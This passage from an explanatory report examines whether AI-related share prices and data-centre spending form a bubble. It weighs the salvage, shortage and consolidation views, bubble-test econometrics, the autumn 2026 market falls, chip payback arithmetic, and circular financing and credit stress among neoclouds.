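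Feeley expects that buyer to care more about the building than the chips. Nvidia ships more GPUs every quarter, but the median American power project completed in 2025 took 61 months from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation. A company with money but no power would therefore wait about five years to earn anything, but could start within months if it bought a powered site. He points out that Nvidia itself has offered guarantees of up to $105 billion to secure land, power and buildings for OpenAI in Ohio. He concludes that creditworthy companies and state-backed investors will buy powered sites for a fraction of what they cost, then produce compute more cheaply than the companies that built them.

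He also uses the telecom precedent against the people who usually cite it. Global Crossing said that its fibre network cost more than $15 billion to build. In December 2003, after the company's bankruptcy, Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, with only $200 million of the old debt and preferred stock remaining. Those terms value the whole business at roughly $600 million, or 4% of the cost of the network. The cable carried traffic for years afterwards, so the public benefited, but as customers of a new, state-backed owner.

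This is an argument against premise 5, that open-source developers will be able to buy or rent the hardware. Feeley accepts premise 3, saying that "the surplus will be in chips". That leaves more room for Doctorow's view than Feeley's emphasis on sites might suggest, because power is a much bigger obstacle for a large cluster than for a small one. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures, each GB300 needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and other building loads. Eight would need about 17 kilowatts, which many university buildings could supply. Ten thousand would need about 21 megawatts and the kind of site Feeley expects the strongest companies to own. Small laboratories could therefore get loose chips for inference and experiments, while the capacity to train a large model passed from one big company to another.

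Feeley's case is weakest on the date of its prices. His $430 million relies on a fall in rents that ends in October 2025, the month from which SemiAnalysis measured the steep rise in one-year contract prices. He says a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change his mind, but that he sees no sign of one. However, his figures track short-term rentals, and one-year contract prices had already risen by almost 40% as of March 2026. He says he would also change his mind if life insurers returned to riskier data-centre loans. Musk exaggerated on this point, at least about 2026. By Feeley's own figures, companies with poor credit ratings issued about 46% of the data-centre bonds sold that year, up from about 24% in 2025, so they could still borrow, though at a higher price.

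### Where the four views part

SemiAnalysis and Feeley could both be right about different years. Chips can be scarce in 2026 and plentiful once the data centers now under construction open, and a neocloud can go bankrupt in either case. The salvage view holds only if owners fail while their chips are still worth running and small buyers can either outbid large ones or get chips without competing with them.

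| | Salvage (Doctorow, DeLong) | Lasting shortage (SemiAnalysis, Todd) | Landfill (Zitron) | Consolidation (Musk, Feeley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will demand repay the spending? | No | SemiAnalysis thinks so; Todd shows only that revenue beat forecasts | No | Perhaps, but many borrowers will run out of credit first |
| Who fails? | AI companies, including owners of chips | Few, while rents are high | Possibly OpenAI and Anthropic; the hyperscalers survive | Many neoclouds |
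| What are older chips worth afterwards? | Little to sell, a lot to use | Nearly as much as before | Possibly nothing | Much less than the powered site |
| Who ends up with the compute? | Scientists, small firms, open-source developers | Its present owners and their largest tenants | Possibly nobody | Companies with good credit, and state-backed investors |
| Premises rejected | None | 1 and 3 | 4, and 2 for the largest owners | 5 |

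## Have share prices outrun value?

Economists split the price of a share, P, into its fundamental value, F, and a remainder, B, which is the bubble:

P = F + B

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the general condition that rational buyers can sustain a bubble only if they expect B to grow at the rate of return they require. In the earlier example of a share paying $5 a year at 5% interest, F was $100 and B was $60, so buyers had to expect B to reach $63 after a year.

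Real bubbles can burst, so the condition applies to the average outcome. Suppose B has a one-in-five chance of dropping to zero each year. To average $63, it must reach $78.75 whenever it survives, because 80% of $78.75 is $63. The share price would then rise from $160 to $178.75, or almost 12%, with no change in what the share pays. The more likely a crash is, the faster the price has to rise beforehand to make the share worth holding. Statisticians therefore look for a price that rises further and further above earnings.

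### The difficulty of measuring value

Anyone can look up P, but F depends on payments that may be decades away. If the payments in the example grow at a steady annual rate, F is the next payment divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. With no growth, F is $5 / 0.05, or $100. With growth of 1.875% a year, F is $5 / 0.03125, or $160, and there is no bubble. The two forecasts differ by only nine cents in the second year's payment.

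Any test of whether prices are right also tests the model of value behind it, which the economist Eugene Fama called the joint-test problem. When an AI share looks too expensive, the market may be wrong, or the analyst may have misjudged the risk or left out a product that does not exist yet. Wang and Chen point out that an AI company's estimated value can change dramatically with small changes in the assumed profit margin, market share or chip life. They suggest estimating fundamental value under several scenarios and tracking the gap between the logarithms of price and value. They would treat a wide gap as a serious warning only if it persisted, kept growing and came with other signs, such as weak sales.

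### Testing for explosive prices

Another approach leaves out F and looks only at the path of the price. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) uses the following procedure.

1. They relate each day's price to the previous day's price, allowing for recent daily changes so that short bursts of momentum don't distort the result. The number that matters is the coefficient on the previous day's price, which they call δ (delta). If δ is 1, each price is the last one plus unpredictable news, a pattern that statisticians call a unit root. If δ is below 1, the price tends to drift back towards an average. If δ is above 1, the price grows in proportion to its own size, so its gains get bigger and bigger. Most unit-root tests ask whether δ is below 1. A bubble test asks whether it is above 1, at the right-hand end of the range, which is why economists call it right-tailed.

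2. They estimate δ from the early part of the data, add one day, estimate it again, and carry on to the end. At each point they multiply the number of days so far by δ minus 1. With 500 days and a δ of 1.002, the result is 1.0.

3. They compare the result with a threshold that a price without a bubble would seldom reach. To set it, they simulated 1,000 bubble-free price series for each of several sample lengths. About nine in ten results fell below one-tenth of the natural logarithm of the number of days, which for 500 days is 0.62. A result of 1.0 would therefore count as explosive.

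4. They date the start of an episode from the day the result goes above the threshold, provided that it stays there for two months. For the end, they look for a month below a separate, higher threshold, which they set from simulated bubbles because an explosive spell leaves the result high.

The best-known earlier version of this test, which Phillips, Wu and Yu published in 2011, assumes that the typical size of a day's price movement never changes. But AI shares are more volatile in some months than in others. In a volatile month, a few large rises in a row can look like acceleration even when the price is moving at random, so a threshold meant for steady markets gives false alarms. For Nvidia, the older method signals a bubble between June and November 2023, when the shares were unusually volatile. Sarkar and Wells prove that their measure still behaves predictably when volatility drifts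 over time, and their simulated prices also have changing volatility.

They applied the test to 12 companies, using daily prices from 2018 into 2026, and to the Nasdaq index.

| Shares | Explosive episode, according to Sarkar and Wells |
|---|---|
| TSMC | From September 2025, continuing when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, continuing when the data ended |
| Micron | From October 2025, continuing when the data ended |
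| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Broadcom, Palantir | Shorter episodes |
| Meta, ASML | Brief episodes at most |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | None |
| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | None |
| Nasdaq index, 1982–2012 | April 1995 to September 2000 |

Some of these results are less firm than they look in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarkar and Wells say Nvidia's episode ran from January to August 2024. They describe short episodes for Meta and ASML but classify neither as a bubble overall for 2022 to 2026. Their method allows only one episode per share, so it could not detect a second one at Nvidia. When they estimated δ over the whole of 2022 to 2026, Micron was the only company whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1.

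For 2022 to 2026, the older method labels 11 of the 12 companies as bubbles, while the new test labels six. Sarkar and Wells attribute the difference to their treatment of volatility, but some of it may come from their higher threshold, which is 0.62 for 500 days, against about 0.02 for the old method. A negative result also doesn't rule out a bubble, because in simulations with highly unstable volatility the new test detected the start of an artificial bubble only about two-thirds of the time.

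A larger difficulty is that the test uses prices alone. If F itself grows explosively, P will too, even when B is zero. Wang and Chen list this as the main weakness of such tests for young technologies. Nvidia's episode began just after unexpectedly strong earnings in November 2023 and ended soon after an earnings announcement in August 2024 that led analysts to raise their forecasts by less than before. Sarkar and Wells take the match with company news as a sign that their dates are right, but the dates would also match if investors were simply responding to profits. Wang and Chen recommend running the test on the ratio of price to sales, or on the gap between price and estimated value. Sarkar and Wells did neither.

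### Bubbles in some layers and earnings in others

Wang and Chen think it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole is a bubble. They divide the industry into layers, including chips, cloud platforms, data centres and power, AI models, and applications, and look for a different weakness in each. They review existing research and propose a plan for future studies, but they ran no new tests.

Wang and Chen find the strongest support for share prices among the chip companies. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. The danger is that investors expect a shortage to last forever, or that customers order twice as many chips as they need while supplies are short and cancel later. The cloud companies have large profits from older businesses, but they may be building partly to keep rivals away from their customers,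 and earning poor returns on it. Wang and Chen see more bubble-like pricing in private companies that develop models, in applications with thin profits that customers can easily abandon, and in speculative data-centre projects. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in places.

Sarkar and Wells found explosive prices mostly among chip companies, which Wang and Chen consider the best supported. These findings are in tension, but both could be true if chip profits grew explosively and raised share prices. The price tests also cannot be applied to the companies that worry Wang and Chen most, because those companies are private and have no daily share price.

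If Wang and Chen are right about where the bubbles are, much of the overpricing is in companies that own few chips. An overvalued application company that failed would leave software, staff looking for jobs and some cancelled cloud contracts. A failed speculative data-centre project might leave a building and servers, so the amount of surplus hardware depends mostly on which part of the industry is overpriced.

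### What usually follows a steep climb

Fama defines a bubble as a strong, irrational price rise that implies a predictable strong fall, and he doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017), the study mentioned earlier, tested this on American industries. Of the 40 industries whose share prices rose steeply, 21 went on to crash, which the study defines as a fall of at least 40%.

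"Bubbles for Fama" supports Fama's view of average returns. After a steep climb, industries on average performed about as well as the wider market over the following two years, because the ones that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years. But the risk of a crash was much higher after larger climbs. An industry that had beaten the market by 50% over two years had a 20% chance of crashing. The chance was 53% for an industry that had beaten it by 100%, and 80% for one that had beaten it by 150%.

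Even investors who correctly spotted a bubble had trouble profiting from it. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the climb first met the definition, and rose another 30% in the meantime. Anyone who bet against them immediately would have faced large losses before the crash.

Greenwood and colleagues also looked for what distinguished the climbs that ended badly. Volatility had usually increased, companies had issued more new shares, the rise had been more abrupt, and young companies' shares had gone up more than those of older ones. Heavy trading accompanied both kinds of climb, and in the American data sales growth did not distinguish them either. The sales result matters for AI because people who deny there is a bubble often point to how fast sales are growing. The evidence is thin, however, because there were only forty cases and some belong to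 the same event. Four of them, in software, hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment, were part of the dot-com boom. International data from 1985 to 2014 gave similar results, including for volatility and new share issues, which makes a coincidence less likely.

### A rise and fall without a bubble

Share prices may also rise and collapse without anyone having overpaid. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models rational investors who do not know how productive a new technology will be. At first only a small part of the economy uses it, so if it fails, few people lose much and investors can offset their losses with other holdings. They therefore do not demand a high return for the risk. As good news arrives, they expect higher profits and share prices rise.

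The same good news makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt everyone at once, and investors can't protect themselves by diversifying. They therefore demand a higher return, which lowers the value of every future payment. A share expected to pay $5 a year indefinitely is worth $100 when investors require a 5% return. If good news raises the expected payment to $6 but also raises the required return to 8%, the share is worth $75. In the model, higher expected profits outweigh the added risk at first but not later, so the price rises and then falls as it would in a bubble.

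Investors in the model never expect share prices to fall. The fall looks inevitable to historians only because they study the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi found support for their account in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares. The Nasdaq's volatility tripled between 1997 and 2002, and they interpret 2002, when share prices hit bottom, as the year the internet's widespread adoption became certain.

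In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model with its creators' code and found that the fall in price depends on a simplifying assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on a single date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected adoption date from never to immediately, so the risk jumps and the price falls. If people can adopt the technology at any time, good news brings the expected date forward gradually, the risk grows slowly, and the price keeps rising. This version can still produce a fall under extreme assumptions, which they consider implausible.

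They also looked for the pattern the theory requires, in which prices fall while profits are still improving. During the dot-com crash, profitability fell along with prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, the profitability and share prices of AI companies rose together. They argue that because most companies were already adopting AI, the theory implies that prices should have started to fall by then. They conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, this theory is unlikely to explain why.

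The finding about profits weakens the case for a bubble at the end of 2025, at least among listed companies. But profits made during a shortage may not last, and a share price based on them lasting can be too high even while profits are growing.

### The falls of autumn 2026

Chinese AI shares fell first and furthest. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, rose about 75% between April and June 2026, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026), and peaked on 30 June at more than 80 times the earnings analysts expected over the coming year. By 27 October the index had lost 40%, or about $480 billion, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). It still traded at about 100 times the past year's earnings, down from a high of nearly 250, while the Nasdaq 100 traded at about 30 times.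 If the high of nearly 250 came at the June peak, buyers were counting on earnings to roughly triple within a year.

China's boom had several of the features that Greenwood and colleagues associate with a crash. Share prices rose abruptly, and investors were especially eager for new companies. Shares in the chipmakers MetaX and Moore Threads jumped 700% and 400% on their first day of trading in 2025. Small investors asked for 8,000 times as many shares in the robot maker Unitree as they were offered. By late October 2026, MetaX and Moore Threads had lost half their value since July, and Unitree had lost half since it started trading in August.

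This is probably the clearest example of an AI share bubble so far, but some of the fall may have reflected a drop in what the companies were worth. Traders blamed high prices, but they also mentioned tax bills and the threat that the United States and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres. Shares in two makers of optical parts that Washington was moving to ban had dropped by about 60%. A company that loses its American customers is worth less, whether or not its shares were overpriced.

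American shares had barely moved by then, with the Nasdaq only 6% below its record. They rallied on 4 November and fell sharply on 5 November, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Plummet As AI Concerns Resurface, Nasdaq Plunges Into Correction Territory* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq's 5.52% loss was its biggest one-day fall in 19 months. Nvidia lost 9.26%, and the chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost more than 17%. The Nasdaq was now in a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high.

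Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, connected the fall with the midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, reported that investors expected more regulation and more scrutiny from Congress. The decline continued in the week to 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell every day and the Nasdaq 100 was close to a bear market, a fall of 20% from its high (Mark, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their worst beating in years*). A 20% fall would be half of what Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash.

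### What falling shares mean for hardware

Suppose the share in the example falls from $160 to $100. If B has vanished and F is unchanged, the company's chips earn what they did before, and there is no surplus. If F has fallen because customers will pay less for compute, some chips may no longer earn back their cost. The share price alone doesn't show which of these has happened. F can also fall for reasons unrelated to idle chips, such as a new tax or a ban on exports.

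Rents are a more direct measure of scarcity, and Ornn's rental price for a B200 rose by about 40% between early September and early December 2026, while the Nasdaq fell. The reported cause of the November fall, possible political limits on new data centres, also suggests scarcity. Such limits would hurt Nvidia, AMD and Micron because companies would buy fewer chips, but the chips already running would face less competition. Chips still waiting for a building may have to wait longer. Small buyers might then find it easier to buy uninstalled chips, while renting time on a working cluster became no cheaper.

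China's crash freed little compute either, as far as anyone has reported. The companies whose shares fell most there make chips, robots and optical parts, and their customers keep what they have bought when share prices fall.

Share prices affect hardware mainly by changing how easily companies can raise money. A hypothetical neocloud with 50 million shares that needs $1 billion for its next cluster could sell 10 million new shares at $100 each, leaving its existing owners with 83% of the company. At $40 it would have to sell 25 million, leaving them with 67%. The owners may well refuse, and lenders may also hesitate when shareholders have less to lose. In China, the investment strategist Hong Hao expected the crash to stop many companies from listing. The same fall would not force Microsoft or Alphabet to sell anything, because they have older businesses to draw on.

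A company that needs to raise money to pay its debts, and can't, may have to give up chips it already owns. If it only wanted the money to expand, it will cancel the expansion, and the chips it would have bought never become surplus. A collapse in share prices could therefore put some hardware on the market while preventing the purchase of much more.

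## Can revenue repay the spending and the debt?

Premise 1 of the case for a useful crash is that the AI industry is spending more than its revenue can repay. This can be tested by comparing what the companies spend with what their customers pay them for as long as the chips generate revenue.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Sterling's figure of $720 billion to $740 billion for four of the largest American technology companies covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Some of the capacity will also serve web search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers, so AI sales do not have to repay all of it. But these companies are investing far more than they used to and borrowing a rising share of the money, as the Bank for International Settlements reported in March in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). In April, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cited projections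 that investment could exceed $3.4 trillion by 2030.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of this capacity. Anthropic added third-quarter accounts to its prospectus on 2 November, a week after first publishing it. OpenAI is privately held and files no accounts, so its figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
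| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion, depending on the report |
| Treatment of sales through cloud partners | Includes them | Includes only its own share, on some channels |

Anthropic's figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which notes that the interim accounts are unaudited. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported OpenAI's total. *OpenAI's quarterly revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time*, from the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), gives the second-quarter figure and explains the difference in accounting.

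That difference makes the two companies' revenues hard to add together. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue, while OpenAI would record $80 on the channels where its method applies. Adding a cloud company's revenue to a model developer's also counts some money twice, because the developer pays the cloud company with money from its own customers.

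Both companies also publicise annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). With $3 billion of usage sales and $500 million of subscriptions, the result would be $45 billion. For a fast-growing company, this is well above its revenue over the past year. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the fall in OpenAI's annualised figure from about $70 billion to $50 billion partly to a change in accounting.

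Growth is slowing at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, though it was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed a disappointing new model and customers who had not increased their spending. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI points to fast growth in advertising.

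Ifeng puts OpenAI's loss at $10.9 billion and Landymore puts it at $13.5 billion. Ifeng's figure is 109% of OpenAI's revenue, the same as the adjusted loss margin in its report, so it probably excludes items such as stock-based pay, which Landymore's may include. By either figure, OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by only about $600 million. A company that loses money by paying extra for scarce chips is in a better position than one that has lost its customers. According to Rijo, the customers Anthropic had a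 year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026.

Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term compute with long contracts. That will lower the price of each GPU-hour, but Anthropic will no longer be able to cut its bill quickly if sales disappoint.

### The payback sum

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips and must earn 10% a year on the money to satisfy its lenders and shareholders. Economists call that 10% the cost of capital. If the chips last *n* years and bring in the same cash each year, the cash needed is

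annual cash = $100 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ)

To recover a $100 billion investment and earn a 10% annual return, a company needs $40.2 billion a year if the investment has a three-year life, or $26.4 billion a year if it has a five-year life. In the three-year case, dividing the payments by 1.10, 1.10² and 1.10³ to allow for the wait gives $36.6 billion, $33.2 billion and $30.2 billion, which add up to the original $100 billion.

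This is cash left over after running costs, so the rent has to be higher. If the owner keeps 60 cents of every dollar of rent after paying for electricity, staff and maintenance, it must collect $44 billion a year on chips that last five years. Anthropic spent about 48% of its revenue on compute in the second quarter of 2026. If the tenant is a model developer that spends half of its revenue on compute, its customers must pay it $88 billion a year to cover that rent.

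| Working life of $100 billion of chips | Cash needed each year | Rent needed each year | AI sales needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $67 billion | $134 billion |
| 4 years | $32 billion | $53 billion | $105 billion |
| 5 years | $26 billion | $44 billion | $88 billion |
| 6 years | $23 billion | $38 billion | $77 billion |

The 60% and the half are assumptions, and different values would change the results a good deal. If the owner kept 75 cents of each dollar, the five-year rent would fall to about $35 billion. If developers became more profitable by spending only a third of their revenue on compute, the sales needed to pay $44 billion of rent would rise to $132 billion. The chip owner and the model developer must both profit from the same final customer.

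OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace. On the assumptions above, that would support $54 billion a year in rent, enough to repay about $123 billion spent on chips that last five years, or $81 billion on chips that last three. The four technology companies plan to spend about six times that $123 billion in 2026 alone.

A fairer comparison accounts for the much longer life of buildings and power equipment. Suppose half of $730 billion goes on chips that last five years and half on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. The chips must return $96 billion a year and the rest $43 billion, or $139 billion in total. That requires about $232 billion a year in rent, or $464 billion in AI sales, which is 4.3 times the current pace of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the chips last only three years, the required sales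 rise to $632 billion.

How alarming this is depends on how fast revenue grows. If the two companies' revenue kept growing at 47% a quarter, it would reach $464 billion in just under a year. At 20% a quarter it would take two years. At 10% it would take almost four, by which time the chips would be near the end of their five-year life and their owners would have gone years without enough cash to cover their costs. In 2026, growth in the industry has ranged from Anthropic's 144% in the second quarter to OpenAI's zero in October and November.

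This calculation is too harsh in treating OpenAI and Anthropic as the only users of the new capacity, since the cloud companies also sell AI to other businesses and use it to improve their own search results and advertisements. But it also counts only one year's spending, $730 billion, which makes it too lenient. If the companies spend as much in 2027, with the same mix of chips and buildings, the required sales double to about $930 billion.

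By early November, Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it to compute and infrastructure, and Rijo describes the payments as running over about two decades. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue would have to grow by about 37% to bring that down to 48% of revenue, the share that compute took in the second quarter. Anthropic grew faster than that in the third quarter alone. The payments will probably be heavier in the early years, though, because some equipment leases last only five years. The signed contracts therefore look affordable if growth slows, but probably not if it stops.

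A chip's lifespan affects the cash needed each year more than the cost of capital does. Raising the cost of capital from 10% to 16% increases the cash needed for five-year chips by 16%, from $26.4 billion to $30.5 billion a year. Shortening their life from five years to three increases it by 52%. Estimates of chips' useful life differ widely, and companies choose the figure they use in their accounts.

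A company that overestimates how long its chips will earn money can be left with debt and no rental income to repay it. Suppose it borrows the whole $100 billion at 10%, expecting to use the chips for five years, and repays $26.4 billion a year. After three years, a new generation of chips makes the old ones too expensive to run, and the rental income stops. The company still owes about $46 billion, even though it made every payment on time. Demand for AI may still be growing, with customers renting newer chips from other companies.

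### Who loses if the revenue falls short

The payback sum does not depend on where the $100 billion came from, but the consequences of a shortfall do.

If a company buys chips with its own profits and they don't earn back what it spent, its shareholders bear the loss. Earnings fall, perhaps for years, but the company has no debt on the chips, so no lender can force it to sell them.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its holders rely on the whole company's ability to repay it. Alphabet can repay its bonds from search advertising even if a data centre stands idle. A neocloud has no such second income, as Feeley points out, so its bondholders take much more of the risk that demand will fall short.

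Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers rather than by banks or the public bond market. These loans seldom trade, so outsiders can't see from a daily price that a borrower is in trouble. The funds often lend to special-purpose vehicles, such as the one that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

Under a lease, a solvent tenant must pay for capacity whether or not it needs it. If the tenant fails, the landlord loses the rent but may still owe money on the building. If the lease is guaranteed, the guarantor pays only when the tenant does not. Guarantees cost almost nothing in a good year, but a supplier that has guaranteed several customers may face all the claims at once, because its customers may fail for the same reason.

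The Bank of England tried to add up these obligations for the largest companies in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, which described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank counts Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). It expects their AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more through bonds than the British government.

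The comparison with Sterling's spending figure is rough, because the Bank counts six companies and Sterling four, but it suggests that bonds pay for at most two-fifths of the spending. Profits from older businesses probably still pay for much of the rest. This supports Zitron's view that the hyperscalers will survive.

The Bank also put the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, about five and a half years of spending at Sterling's 2026 rate. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this total counts obligations rather than losses, and includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as existing debt. The companies will pay many of these bills out of ordinary income over many years, and may never have to honour some of the guarantees. But they cannot cancel the commitments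 if sales disappoint, and the Bank warned that they could come under strain if people came to expect less revenue from AI.

It also raised the concern that outsiders cannot tell who would lose money. A technology company might help finance a data centre, supply its equipment, rent its capacity and guarantee its debts, all through a separate company that does not appear on the technology company's balance sheet. An investor who owns the technology company's bonds and part of a private loan to the separate company may think these are two different risks.

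In April the IMF judged that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". It thought the war in the Middle East was more likely to cause trouble, because it could slow AI investment and reduce the value of companies that relied on such financing. By November the Bank of England was more worried about the size of the financing, which it thought might be pushing up interest rates around the world. Neither institution forecast a crash. The Bank reported that sharp falls in AI shares that month had little effect on other markets and that Britain's financial system coped well.

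### One forecast counted several times

Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic is a well-documented case of circular financing, in which Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies its compute and sells Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers. Google and Microsoft also resell the models, and Anthropic owes the three companies at least $269 billion for compute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

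Amazon's investment in Anthropic could pay for only part of what Anthropic buys from it. Even the full $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years, and the $5 billion already invested would last about six months at an average of $10 billion a year. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. In the second quarter, Anthropic's customers paid it about twice what it spent on compute, so its payments to Amazon reflected real sales.

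OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, looked much more circular in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors cites OpenAI's audited accounts for that year, which Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Investors supplied the difference. Microsoft could truthfully report the payments as revenue, but some of them reflected investors' willingness to fund OpenAI rather than demand for its products.

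Circular deals also make a single forecast look like several independent ones. Suppose Anthropic expects to sell $40 billion of AI in a future year and signs a contract for $20 billion of cloud capacity to serve those customers. The cloud company adds $20 billion to its reported future revenue. It orders chips, and the chipmaker reports strong orders. A developer signs a long lease with the cloud company and borrows against it to construct a building, and a power company plans a plant to supply the site. The cloud company also owns Anthropic shares, which it values using the $40 billion forecast.

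The cloud contracts, the chip orders, the lease, the power plant and the rising value of the shares all depend on Anthropic's guess about how much its customers will buy. An analyst who cited them alongside Anthropic's plans as six signs of demand from six well-informed companies would be counting the same guess six times. If customers buy only $25 billion, Anthropic needs less capacity than it ordered, and everyone who relied on the contract is affected at once. The contract shifts some of the loss to Anthropic, but only while Anthropic can pay.

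The forecast may still be right, because suppliers often know more about demand in a new industry than other investors do. But their investment is weaker evidence when they also profit from the customer's orders. Under the terms Anthropic set for its share sale in November, companies in the AI chip supply chain were to buy about $26 billion of shares, according to Parekh. Whatever they thought of the share price, these companies stood to benefit if Anthropic had more money to spend on chips.

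The best way to avoid counting one forecast several times is to look for money from outside the circle, from people who buy AI to use it. By Zitron's figures, only about $10 billion of Microsoft's AI revenue in its last financial year came from customers other than OpenAI, while its capital expenditure was more than ten times that amount.

### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

Lenders were still easing their terms in the first half of 2026. In June the data-centre company Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave would use, down from the 10% it paid the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave sold its own bonds that month at a yield of 9.675%. Its total debt at the end of June was $35.6 billion.

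A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond until it is repaid. The interest payments are fixed, so the yield rises when the price falls. By the week ending 16 October, CoreWeave's June bonds yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), described the price as distressed, a word traders use when they think a borrower may well fail to repay. The price of CoreWeave's debt fell again the following week, when a Korean neocloud's share offering went badly, though analysts thought neoclouds still had other ways to raise money, according to Burns's *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (2026).

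*Neoclouds Stack* (2026), from Second Order by TKN, reported in late October that Nebius had borrowed from Citi for 364 days while the market for riskier bonds was on hold until after the midterm elections. Short loans like this keep construction going, but the borrower has to find another lender within a year.

The elections did not relieve the pressure on CoreWeave's debt. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16% by 6 November. CNBC connected the rise with new political obstacles to data centres. The bond pays 9.625% a year, so at a 16% yield a buyer would pay roughly $77 for each $100 that CoreWeave owes. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. Lenders had become somewhat more cautious about AI in general, but they were much more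 worried about companies that borrow heavily to rent out chips.

On 13 November Sirois (2026), in *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*, reported that both CoreWeave and Nebius had more orders than they could fill. The squeeze therefore fits Feeley's account, in which a neocloud can run out of credit while every chip is busy. It does not show that lenders expect demand to fall, although some may. Higher rates do not change what CoreWeave pays on the fixed-rate bonds it has already sold, but they make its next cluster more expensive, because borrowing at 16% instead of 9.675% adds about $63 million a year in interest for every $1 billion. If a neocloud agreed a fixed price with its customer before the squeeze, the contract may no longer cover the cost of the chips.

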